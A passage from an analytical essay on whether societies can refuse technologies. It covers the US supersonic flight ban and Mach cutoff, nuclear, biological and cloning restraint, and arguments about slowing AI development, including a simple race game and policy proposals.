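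Flights over the ocean are a better comparison, because the ban did not apply to them. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003, in about half the usual time. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, bought it, and together they flew 14 aircraft. No manufacturer built a successor. If supersonic travel had been a good business where it was legal, someone would probably have replaced Concorde on the busiest ocean routes.

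The Soviet Union let its supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, fly between Moscow and Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan, a route entirely over land. Aeroflot, the state airline, stopped carrying passengers on it in 1978, after 55 flights. But the Tu-144 was unreliable, so its failure is weak evidence about how a better aircraft would have done.

Both comparisons may make cost look more important than it was. Developing an airliner costs about the same whether the manufacturer sells 14 or 500. If access to land routes had doubled or tripled the market, the development cost per aircraft would have fallen, and later models might have been more efficient. Promoters of the Boeing 2707 forecast that airlines would buy about 500 by 1990 even if it flew supersonically only over water. Concorde's sales suggest this forecast was as unrealistic as the Atomic Energy Commission's forecasts for nuclear power.

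The ban changed how airlines used the few supersonic aircraft they had. In 1979 Braniff, an American airline, began flying Concorde between Washington and Dallas at just below the speed of sound. Passengers gained almost nothing over an ordinary jet, and Braniff stopped the next year. Without the ban, Braniff could have flown the route much faster and might have kept it going longer.

Few people tried to use the exception in the rule. The FAA reports that it has issued only four special permits to exceed Mach 1. The first, in 2003, was for a privately built spaceplane. The others went to the business-jet maker Gulfstream in 2010, the start-up Boom Supersonic in 2024 and Hermeus, which makes uncrewed aircraft, in 2026. An industry desperate to prove that it could fly without booms would have asked sooner. But a permit covered only test flights in a limited area, and a company had little reason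 to perfect a quiet aircraft that it could not sell for use over land.

On this evidence, cost would have kept supersonic airliners rare even without the ban. The ban probably prevented a few expensive flights over land, and perhaps a market in supersonic business jets, whose owners care less about fuel costs.

### Flying supersonically without a boom

The technique that led the FAA to reconsider is called Mach cutoff. It works because sound travels faster in warm air than in cold air. Sound travels at roughly 295 metres per second at an airliner's cruising height, where the temperature is about −56°C, and at about 340 metres per second near the ground, at 15°C.

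A shock wave heading down from a supersonic aircraft therefore speeds up as it descends. The lower part of the wave gets ahead of the upper part, which bends the wave's path upward. At the height where the local speed of sound equals the aircraft's speed, the wave is travelling horizontally, and it then turns back up. If that height is above the ground, people below hear no boom.

On a windless day, an aircraft can keep its boom from reaching the surface by flying no faster than the speed of sound at the ground. That speed is about 340 metres per second, or Mach 1.15 at an altitude where sound travels at 295 metres per second. At Mach 1.10 the aircraft flies at 325 metres per second, and in a standard atmosphere its boom turns back about four kilometres up. At Mach 1.15 the boom turns back only a few hundred metres up, which leaves little margin for error. Colder weather lowers the limit.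 When the air at the ground is −10°C, sound travels through it at 325 metres per second, and the boom of an aircraft flying at Mach 1.15 will reach the ground.

Wind changes the highest Mach number an aircraft can reach without a boom at the surface, but it hardly changes how soon passengers arrive. An aircraft flying into a headwind of 30 metres per second could reach Mach 1.25 without a surface boom, but it would cover the ground at only 340 metres per second, or 760 miles per hour.

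Mach cutoff would save passengers a modest amount of time. Ordinary airliners fly at 550 to 600 miles per hour, according to the FAA's *Supersonic Flight*. Ignoring the climb and descent, a 2,500-mile crossing of the United States takes about 4 hours 20 minutes at 575 miles per hour and 3 hours 20 minutes with Mach cutoff at 760. At Concorde's Mach 2 it would take less than two hours, so Mach cutoff saves less than half as much time as Concorde could have saved over land.

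Concorde could not have made much use of the technique anyway. Its designers shaped it for Mach 2, and it needed its afterburners, which inject extra fuel into the exhaust, to accelerate from just below the speed of sound to Mach 1.7. Cruising at Mach 1.15 would therefore have wasted a lot of fuel.

By 2025 it had become easier to predict where a sonic boom will go on a particular day, though the physics was already known. An operator has to know the temperature and wind along the whole route, allow for hills, calculate the highest safe speed and keep to it. NASA has published software that does the calculation when the weather is known. In 2012 it flew a fighter jet to measure the effect and found that only a low rumble, about as loud as background street noise, reached the ground. In February 2025 Boom Supersonic demonstrated Mach cutoff with its test aircraft, the XB-1.

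NASA is also trying to make the boom itself quieter. Its X-59, unlike the aircraft flown over Oklahoma City, is shaped to keep the separate shock waves from merging, so people should hear a soft thump instead of a crack. Such an aircraft would not have to stay below Mach 1.15 over land. Aerospace America reports that the X-59 has broken the sound barrier, and NASA plans to fly it over communities and ask residents what they think of the sound.

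### From a speed limit to a noise limit

President Trump signed an executive order on 6 June 2025 directing the FAA to repeal the ban. The deadline was 3 December 2025, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, but the FAA didn't publish its proposal until 2 July 2026. The public had until 17 August to comment.

Under the proposal, a civil aircraft could fly at any speed over the United States if its boom did not exceed 0.11 psf at the ground. That is about an eighteenth of the pressure from Concorde, and less than a tenth of the average in any period of the Oklahoma City tests. An operator would have to show by measurement or modelling that its aircraft can meet the limit, and that it has a way to meet it on ordinary flights. The operator would no longer need a permit for each test area.

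A second rule will cover noise at take-off and landing, and set a final limit for supersonic cruising. The FAA aims to finish both rules by mid-2027. It does not expect manufacturers to apply for approval of a new airliner until the second is in place. Two companies are developing supersonic passenger aircraft for use in the United States.

Congress may write the change into law. The House of Representatives passed the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act by voice vote on 24 March 2026, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill on 22 July. AVweb's *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight* reports that the House version would allow supersonic flight without a special permit only if no boom reaches the ground, and would hold supersonic aircraft to the current noise standards for ordinary ones. By early December the full Senate had not voted and the FAA had not issued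 a final rule. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

The old rule banned supersonic flight over land, whereas the new one would limit the harm from its noise. A speed limit is easy to enforce because anyone tracking an aircraft can tell how fast it is going. But it gives manufacturers no credit for being quiet, since a silent aircraft at Mach 1.05 breaks the law as much as a loud one at Mach 2. A noise limit rewards quieter designs, but someone has to check the noise. The FAA expects that operators will mostly show they meet the limit through test flights, then rely on weather data and software. It has asked whether it should review only the test method and not daily operations. If it did, a boom could reach a city because of a bad forecast, and the FAA might learn of it only from complaints.

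The limit of 0.11 psf also has a weakness, which is that the FAA did not base it on what people can tolerate. The agency says the data to do so do not exist. Instead, it used NASA's flights and a 1980 study of Concorde's booms in New England to pick a level at which people heard only a rumble or nothing. The environmental groups Earthjustice and the Sierra Club object that the FAA has not shown this level to be acceptable, according to Avi-Go. They also say that peak pressure is a poor measure of what people hear.

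They are right about the measure, though it could make the limit too strict as well as too lax. A sudden jump in pressure sounds much louder than a gradual rise to the same peak, so a limit on the peak might allow some unpleasant noises and exclude an aircraft like the X-59, whose thump hardly bothers anyone. The FAA says its proposal would not admit such aircraft if they exceed 0.11 psf. The limit looks cautious for Mach cutoff, because the sharp part of the boom never reaches the ground. But the proposal leaves out "focus booms", which are louder than ordinary booms and occur when an aircraft accelerates past Mach 1 or turns steeply. The FAA excluded them because they are brief and affect a small area.

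### Delay, or a different aircraft?

If the technology is defined as any civil aircraft that flies faster than sound over land, the ban only delayed it. The ban will have lasted about 54 years if the FAA finishes on time, and Kelly could add it to his list. Fear of falling behind also helped to end it, as Ellul would have expected. The executive order is called *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, is working on a common standard for quieter booms, but the FAA decided not to wait because the standard will not be ready until 2031.

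The ban has lasted for the kind of airliner that Boeing and Concorde's makers wanted to fly across continents in the 1970s. That aircraft would have crossed the country at more than twice the speed of sound, making a boom all the way. Such flights are still illegal and would remain so under the FAA's proposal and the House bill. In 1973 the FAA said it was banning booms rather than speed, so repealing the speed limit while still prohibiting booms is consistent with its original aim.

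The second description is better for judging whether people controlled the technology, because they objected to the boom. The restriction also changed what engineers are trying to build. Nobody would fly at Mach 1.15 over Kansas if Mach 2 were allowed, and NASA would have had much less reason to design an aircraft around the shape of its shock waves. Boom plans an airliner that will cruise at Mach 1.7 over the ocean and slow down over land. By contrast, American utilities that returned to nuclear power built much the same kind of reactor as before.

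This outcome was possible only because the harm could be separated from the speed. An aircraft can fly fast without being heard, at least up to a point, whereas the harm from CFCs could not be separated from their use. Where engineers can remove the harm, a ban on the whole activity will probably come under pressure eventually. Replacing it with a limit on the harm need not be a defeat for the people who wanted the ban.

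The 1973 ban could still come to look like a simple postponement, because the limit of 0.11 psf is interim and the second rule has to weigh what communities will accept against what is economically reasonable. If the FAA raises the limit step by step to suit manufacturers, people may eventually hear booms that they were once protected from. Airlines may also find a saving of one hour over land too small to pay for, in which case the repeal will have very little practical effect.

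The new rule would also protect people only from noise. When Congress considered loosening the ban in 2018, environmentalists and public health advocates warned that supersonic aircraft could increase pollution and damage to the climate, according to Roll Call's *SSTs Could Fly Again as Congress Targets Supersonic Ban* (2018). The speed limit incidentally kept that harm down over land, but a limit on overpressure will not, however much fuel the quieter aircraft burn.

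## Whether a technology with a decisive advantage can be refused

A country can do without supersonic airliners, burn coal instead of uranium, buy soybeans abroad and cool its refrigerators with something other than CFCs. None of the four technologies would have let one country defeat or impoverish another, so someone who believes technological development is inevitable can accept all four cases and still argue that societies give up only what they can spare. Barnett and colleagues make this argument and propose nuclear weapons as the proper test.

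### Judging the advantage beforehand

The reply can be tested only if we can identify which technologies offer a decisive advantage without looking at which ones people built. Otherwise, as Drago objected, no case could count against the claim. Suppose physicists had persuaded every government in 1940 not to build the atomic bomb. Textbooks might now describe it as an extravagant idea that would never have worked, and people who accept the claim would count it among the technologies societies could do without.

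Whether a technology offered a decisive advantage is best judged by what people believed before they knew the outcome. Secret assessments and spending are better evidence of this than speeches, because promoters exaggerate in public. To be decisive, the expected gain must also be a gain over rivals, and it must come too quickly for a rival to wait and catch up later.

Asking which societies survived is no substitute for this. *No True Scotland* points out that it is hard to use competition among societies as a measure without counting only the survivors. It also notes that complex states sometimes fell to rivals with simpler technology, as some did to the Sea Peoples, who raided the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC.

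Governments act on what they believe, even when they are mistaken. If a government refused a technology that it expected to bring a decisive advantage, that would be evidence that the temptation can be resisted, whether or not the government then fell behind.

### How many countries were going to have the bomb

Nuclear weapons pass this test easily. According to *Not That Bad* (van der Meer, 2011), political and military elites in many countries in the 1950s and early 1960s thought them acceptable, desirable and even necessary. They expected a bomb to deter any attacker and to make its owner a regional power.

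President Kennedy told reporters in March 1963 that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and 15 to 25 at some point in the 1970s (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). He was drawing on a secret memorandum from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) reproduces McNamara's estimates of how soon each country could test a weapon and how much it wanted one. The table lists some of these estimates alongside the outcomes.

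| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Built none |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Had weapons by about 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Ended its weapons research |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Built none |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Built none |
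| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Built none |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Gave up |

McNamara thought that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Israel, India, South Africa, Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany. Only China and Israel did. India and South Africa built them later, and the other four never did. McNamara's estimates did not include Pakistan or North Korea, which both eventually built them.

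Kennedy's figure is a poor counterfactual, much like the Atomic Energy Commission's forecasts for reactors. Three months after the press conference, American intelligence agencies secretly concluded that nuclear weapons would not spread widely over the next ten years, although more countries would become able to build them. Restraint looks less surprising compared with that estimate than with Kennedy's figure. The National Security Archive (2005), which published the 1963 estimate, also has one from 1957 that gave Japan an even chance of building a bomb. Van der Meer notes that many forecasters failed to separate what states could do from what they wanted to do.

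Nine of the world's more than 190 states have nuclear weapons today. Verfassungsblog reports that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Subtracting the nine current arsenals leaves 71 to 76 percent of those programmes without an arsenal today.

That share depends heavily on what counts as having "considered" the bomb. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored nuclear weapons, 17 that launched a programme and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. (Another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 launched programmes.) The 10 include South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. So most of the countries that explored nuclear weapons do not have them, but more than half of those that launched a programme succeeded.

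McNamara's ratings also support the case for inevitability better than the totals do. He rated only four countries' motivation above "moderate": China, Israel, Egypt and France, which had already tested a weapon in 1960. All but Egypt built arsenals. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear arms, but both refused, and American analysts judged in 1966 that it could not build them without substantial outside help.

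### Why most countries stopped

McNamara expected India and Japan to decide whether to build nuclear weapons according to what China did. China tested a bomb in October 1964. India, which had no nuclear-armed protector, later built one, while Japan, which the United States had promised to defend, did not. One comparison proves little, and the Japanese had their own reasons to hate the weapon. But *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, also holds that for half a century American security guarantees reduced other states' incentives to seek the bomb.

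A country under an American guarantee gets the advantage of nuclear weapons through its ally. The alliance substitutes for a national arsenal, as HFCs did for CFCs, so Japan, Italy and West Germany are weak evidence that a state can refuse a decisive advantage. Sweden is stronger evidence. It belonged to no alliance, ran covert weapons research in the 1950s and 1960s, and was perhaps two or three years from a test, but it gave up the research as the public turned against the bomb. Even so, Swedish leaders may have privately counted on American help in a war.

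The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them and bars every other member from having them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check civilian nuclear plants. According to SWP, the treaty rests on each country giving up the bomb because it expects its neighbours to do the same, so that none suffers a serious disadvantage. This answers Ellul's argument from competition, because a country that refuses a weapon alone may lose to a rival that builds it, but neither falls behind if both refuse.

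In its early years, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did little to stop countries that were determined to build the bomb. France and China declined to join, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which all had active weapons programmes. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, excerpted in Bunk, describes the treaty as the product of a tacit partnership between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier." Many members had probably decided against the bomb before they signed.

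Even so, Herzog (2025) observes in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* that renouncing nuclear weapons is a sacrifice for any state, since none can foresee its future security, yet most states have done it. The treaty now has 191 members. SWP counts more than 20 states that have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since it entered into force in 1970, of which only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today. If the treaty had merely recorded decisions already made, so many states would not have considered acquiring nuclear weapons afterward.

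Outside pressure worked mainly on weaker states. Suppliers of nuclear technology agreed not to sell sensitive materials to countries they suspected, which van der Meer credits with slowing the spread. In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected secret nuclear site in Syria. American officials also considered a preventive attack on China in the early 1960s and proposed carrying it out jointly with the Soviet Union, but Moscow refused and Washington accepted a Chinese bomb. Some of the "abandoned" programmes were therefore stopped by other countries, so they are little evidence of whether a country could have given up the weapon by its own choice.

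Cost only partly explains why countries went without nuclear weapons. The American estimate of June 1963 put the price of a plant that could make two plutonium bombs a year at no more than $180 million, or a little under $1 billion in 2005 dollars. Bombers and missiles cost much more. Sweden or Italy could have afforded a small arsenal, but cost was a real obstacle for a poor country without engineers.

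By 1985 American intelligence analysts thought that governments in the developing world saw less to gain from the bomb than earlier estimates had assumed. The costs had risen and the expected gains had shrunk, partly because nuclear power, which gives a country both expertise and an excuse, had lost much of its appeal. For many of these governments the bomb never offered a decisive advantage, so their restraint doesn't show that a technology with one can be refused. This is a fair point in favor of inevitability because it rests on how governments judged the weapon at the time.

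America's allies may not keep refusing nuclear weapons. A majority of South Koreans want them, according to a survey reported in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026), and politicians in Poland, Finland, Sweden and Germany have raised the question of independent nuclear options. Most of these countries doubt the American security guarantee, as one would expect if the guarantee had kept them from seeking nuclear weapons. The German research institute SWP knows of no American ally that has decided to build a bomb.

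### What the strongest powers did

The two superpowers did not show each other restraint. In October 1949, a few weeks after the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Some of them hoped that American restraint would set an example. President Truman overruled them three months later, in January 1950, largely because the Soviet Union might build one anyway, which it was already trying to do. This is about as clean a test as history offers of whether a leading power will refuse a weapon with an apparently decisive advantage when knowledgeable people propose it.

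The leading powers have also kept their nuclear weapons. The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), and Russia and the United States own about 83 percent of the usable ones. The total was roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. In 2010 Kelly called the reduction in warheads the one worldwide relinquishment that seemed to be working, but it has since nearly stopped. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that usable stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in a year, and SIPRI expects the overall total to start rising too. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

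The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that nobody can force nuclear-armed states to disarm, and that their leaders feel disarming unilaterally would destroy them politically. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear arsenal and then given it up. It made six bombs, ended the programme in 1989 and dismantled them. By then the Cold War was ending, and South Africa had no nuclear-armed rival nearby.

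Ukraine gave up more warheads but had less control over them. It inherited the world's third-largest stockpile when the Soviet Union broke up. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, explains that Ukraine could not operate the weapons and would have had to turn them into a programme of its own. In 1994 it agreed to hand them to Russia in return for security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia later invaded. Some observers now call the decision naive, and other governments have surely noticed what happened. If an independent arsenal would have prevented the invasion, Ukraine refused a decisive advantage and suffered for it. But Russia and the United States might never have let it finish building one.

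A secret 1960s government report on proliferation, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, warned that other countries were unlikely to forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. The race went on for another two decades, but most of those countries have so far abstained.

States have refused to use nuclear weapons more consistently than they have refused to own them. No state has exploded one in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation explains this between nuclear powers, but the United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons on opponents who had none. Van der Meer attributes the restraint to a "taboo", a shared sense that the weapons are too horrific to use, and adds that nobody can guarantee it will last. The taboo also does not cover threats,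 and Russia has gained from its arsenal without firing it by frightening other countries away from helping Ukraine.

### Biological weapons

The United States worked on biological weapons for a quarter of a century, until President Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapon rather than limit its numbers or use. The leading powers appeared to have given up biological weapons, although they had refused to give up the hydrogen bomb.

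The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly violated it. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but developed weapons. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat. The truth came out gradually after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

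The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union ran little risk of exposure and could not be sure that the United States had really stopped. Ken Alibek, second in command at Biopreparat before he emigrated, later said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In a rivalry like this one, even a sincere promise may do little to reassure the other side if nobody can check it.

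Whether the United States gave up anything valuable by renouncing germ weapons is disputed. Nixon's advisers thought that the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that America could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons anyway. They also saw that germ weapons were cheap, so developing them further would mostly show poorer enemies how to threaten the United States. But American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that a single aircraft could spread an infectious agent across thousands of square kilometres, and Soviet leaders evidently thought the weapons were worth a great deal of money.

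Judged by what people believed beforehand, the evidence on whether biological weapons offered a decisive advantage is mixed. Soviet leaders acted as if the advantage was large, while American leaders, who had better data than almost anyone, decided they could do without it. The United States does not seem to have fallen behind as a result, since nobody has identified anything the Soviet Union gained from its secret stocks. Verfassungsblog lists biological weapons programmes among its cases of restraint, but only as ones that were "slowed or limited in their efficacy". The American decision is the best example of a leading power giving up a working weapon while its main rival kept one. It is less impressive than it sounds, because the United States still had some 27,000 nuclear warheads.

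Chemical weapons fit the same pattern, because the great powers accepted a deadline for giving up a weapon they could replace. Van der Meer judges the effort to control chemical weapons more successful than the nuclear one, because the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention obliges every member to destroy its stocks by a set date. The NPT sets no such date for the five nuclear powers.

### Cloning and gene-edited children

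In 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult animal. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning, and governments elsewhere took similar steps. Britain made human cloning a crime in 2001. The United States never passed a national ban, so in some states the obstacles for a private clinic were regulators, lawyers and reputation more than criminal law.

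Many people expected the restrictions on human cloning to fail. The physicist Richard Seed wrote in 1998 that cloning was inevitable and that someone else would do it if he did not. *Wired* magazine predicted on its February 2001 cover that someone would clone a human within 12 months, and the head of one biotechnology company told the magazine that somebody had surely done it already. Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, reviewed these predictions in 2024 and found that none had come true.

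Karpf argues that the predictions relied on a false picture of science, in which a lone genius breaks the rules. Cloning Dolly took 277 attempts. A team that tried to clone a person would have to deceive its university's ethics board for years and risk every member's career, and private investors rarely pay for research so far from a product. Without public money and respectable laboratories, a rogue scientist would have few resources.

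It is hard to judge how much the bans on human cloning achieved, because cloning was also difficult and dangerous. But breeders and pet owners can now pay for cloned animals, and in January 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced that they had cloned two monkeys by the method used for Dolly the sheep, after transferring dozens of embryos. Someone who accepted a similar rate of failed pregnancies could probably clone a human being. Almost nobody is willing to put women and children through that, and no one has shown that a human has been cloned.

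Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, went differently. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos. His aim was to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to infect cells. A third child was born the next year. Chinese investigators found that he had forged ethics papers and evaded supervision, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison and convicted two colleagues.

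This was the rogue laboratory that people had predicted for cloning, and it had done what Karpf thought no research team would risk. The tool probably made the difference. By 2018 gene editing was cheap and efficient, and a fertility clinic could supply the rest, so a small group needed neither 277 attempts nor a large budget. Peer pressure and funding rules work well against projects that take many people many years, but much less well against one that a few people can finish before anyone notices.

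The births confirm the most literal form of the inevitability claim, that somebody would do it, but they did not start a rush. China tightened its criminal law in 2021 to cover implanting edited or cloned human embryos. A 2020 survey of national policies by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing, a few with exceptions, and no country that clearly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has used the annual budget since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial.

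Pressure on these rules has grown. In 2025 three international societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, while American start-ups began raising money for research on editing embryos. One of them, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding. By the end of that year no regulator had approved a pregnancy with an edited embryo. At the start of 2026 most governments prohibited heritable editing, but a few companies hoped to do it, so the technology may yet prove to have been delayed rather than refused.

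Neither technology passes the test for a decisive advantage, because any gain over rivals would come too slowly, as Barnett and colleagues argued about cloning. Both cases are evidence against the claim that someone will always pursue whatever is useful and possible on a large scale, but they have little bearing on what a government will do when it fears losing a war.

### Possession, spread and use

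Prediction six was that no society can long refuse a technology that offers a decisive advantage. So far this is false as a claim about every society, because Sweden and many others have gone more than fifty years without a weapon they could have built. It holds up much better for the strongest rivals. There is no clear case of two such rivals both refusing a weapon altogether when they distrusted each other and neither had a substitute for it.

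Limits on who else gets the weapon are far more common, partly because they suit those who already have it. SWP notes that the NPT keeps the nuclear club exclusive and helps its members keep influence over their allies. Nixon's advisers reasoned similarly about germ weapons. Non-nuclear countries may also benefit from the treaty, but competition is still at work when a strong state persuades a weak one to abstain.

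The strongest rivals have also accepted limits when they could verify each other's compliance. Treaties capped American and Soviet, later Russian, long-range nuclear forces for most of the period from 1972 to 2026. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, but van der Meer judges that its network of 337 monitoring facilities makes a secret test almost impossible. Only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century. The restraint on testing is now under strain. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing, and in February 2026 the American government accused China of having tested in secret, citing seismic data.

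## What the record implies for AI

Many people who build AI expect it to bring a decisive advantage, in business as well as in war. How much we can learn about AI from past restraint depends on whether they are right, and on whether rivals could check that the others had stopped developing it.

### Slowing AI as an ordinary policy

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argues that holding AI back would be less radical than it sounds, because people hold back valuable technologies all the time. Grace considers several ways governments or companies could do this: slowing AI research in general, moving money and people from dangerous work to safer work, or halting particular kinds of work until someone shows they are safe.

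Some of Grace's examples come from medicine. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, an infection that kills about 500,000 people a year. Grace also thinks profit drives development less than people assume, even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930, but nobody seriously tried to develop the mould into a drug until 1939.

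Penicillin is good evidence against the idea that inventions arrive as soon as they become possible. It is weaker evidence about AI, because several of the world's richest companies are racing to build better AI, whereas nobody was racing to make penicillin in 1930. Still, an eleven-year delay would be long for AI, since ChatGPT is only four years old. Grace complains that people often treat a restriction as worthless unless it would last forever.

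Some writers think a lasting restriction would be worse than useless. Matthew Barnett, later a founder of Mechanize, argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would eventually require a worldwide police state. Research might move to permissive countries, and better algorithms might let people build advanced AI on a personal computer. AI Impacts replies in *Muddling Along* that ordinary regulation has stopped progress in single industries while the rest of society carried on. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and when regulation destroys one of these clusters, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. Algorithms would also improve more slowly once money and talent left the field.

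Europe's experience with GM crops is a partial counterexample, because BASF moved its plant research to North Carolina. It could do so because the United States already had a thriving industry. Both the United States and China have thriving AI industries, so if only one country imposed a ban, researchers could move to the other. AI Impacts' argument is much stronger for a ban that covers both countries.

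Most of AI Impacts' evidence comes from global pauses of about 50 years, which it considers a useful guide to a pause of 100 years but not to one of 1,000. It acknowledges that AI research is easy to do remotely, that finished systems are easy to copy, and that simple economic models predict large gains for whoever adopts powerful AI. It answered in 2023 that politicians could not tell promises of such gains from the usual hype. That answer is weaker now that AI has made breakthroughs in mathematics and does much of the work of software engineers.

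### When it makes sense to race

The usual objection to slowing down is that someone less careful will win. Grace examines this with a simple game in which two rivals have ten units each and building a weapon costs one unit. If only one builds, it takes the other's ten. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, but if both build, they end up worse off than if neither had.

Now suppose that building has a chance *p* of ruining everyone, in which case each side loses ten units. The table shows the average result for one side.

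| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |
| Refrain | 0 | −10 |

If *p* is below 45 percent, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, and if it is above 90 percent, refraining is. Between those values, each side should do what it expects its rival to do. Grace works through the case of a 50 percent risk, in which a side gets −1 if it builds alone and −6 if both build.

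Grace points out that these payoffs are invented and that extinction would be far worse than losing ten times a research budget. If ruin means a loss of 100 units instead of ten, a side whose rival refrains should also refrain once *p* passes about 8 percent. In a survey that Grace cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. The 90 percent threshold stays the same because a side that refrains while its rival builds faces the same ruin. A larger loss therefore makes a mutual halt more attractive, but it gives a side that expects its rival to cheat no more reason to refrain.

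Many people inside AI companies describe their position in much this way. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading companies, warns that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a coordinated slowdown would need, but it does not call for a pause. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Signing requires little of them, and a leading company might welcome rules that hold back all its competitors. But the statement is at least evidence that many people working at these companies would prefer AI development to be slower.

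Rivals can also race because they misjudge each other. Technology and Society recounts how Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that a new kind of bomb was possible. The warning helped start the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build the bomb before Germany did. But Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. Warnings about AI could also help start a race if each government concludes that its only defence is to develop the technology first.

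### Levers without a blueprint

Barnett and colleagues think AI's benefits are too general and come too quickly for anyone to refuse. AI could in principle do any task, whereas a reactor only makes electricity, so AI could raise productivity in almost every industry. Most of Grace's examples don't count against this argument, because a country that went without a strep A vaccine did not become less productive than its neighbours in every industry at once.

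The argument assumes that whoever builds powerful AI will keep the gains. Barnett and colleagues weigh the loss of human jobs against cures and economic growth, but they do not consider that the builders might lose control of the AI. If that risk is large, powerful AI is a much smaller advantage than it appears, and perhaps none. Much of the disagreement with Grace is therefore about how dangerous AI is, which the history of other technologies cannot settle.

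Maas takes a position between these two. He concludes in a Verfassungsblog essay that history suggests ways to encourage restraint but "does not provide a blueprint for a reliable policy path". A technology was easier for one country to give up when it needed long development with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell along the way, when it belonged to a single institution, or when the public disliked it. Maas judged in 2022 that AI had these features weakly or not at all. Developers could not sell a nuclear-powered aircraft before finishing it, but AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next.

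Public dislike has grown since then. Tech Policy Press describes the AI Resist List, a public database of lawsuits, labour organizing and local campaigns against the AI industry around the world. Like Maas's list, it cannot show how often resistance works. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examines individual algorithms that people criticized and finds that public awareness, visible criticism and regulation all affected whether an organization abandoned one. But an organization that drops one algorithm can install another, so these cases are more like product recalls than the phase-out of CFCs.

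Maas suggests measures less direct than a ban. Lawyers and officials could change how policymakers see AI, alter the interests of the agencies involved, or redirect investment in the hardware that AI needs. Whether any of these would work depends on how AI differs from technologies that people have restrained before.

### AI beside the four cases

| | Nuclear power | GM crops | CFCs | Supersonic flight | AI |
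|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | A few reactor builders | A few large seed companies | A few large producers | A few, mostly state-funded | A few leaders, many followers |
| Substitutes | Coal and gas | Conventional seed | In prospect, but costly | Ordinary jets | Weaker AI and human workers |
| Visibility of harm | Rare, dramatic accidents | No confirmed harm from Europe's GM maize | Hidden until scientists measured it | Obvious to everyone under the route | Some incidents, but the worst harms are forecasts |
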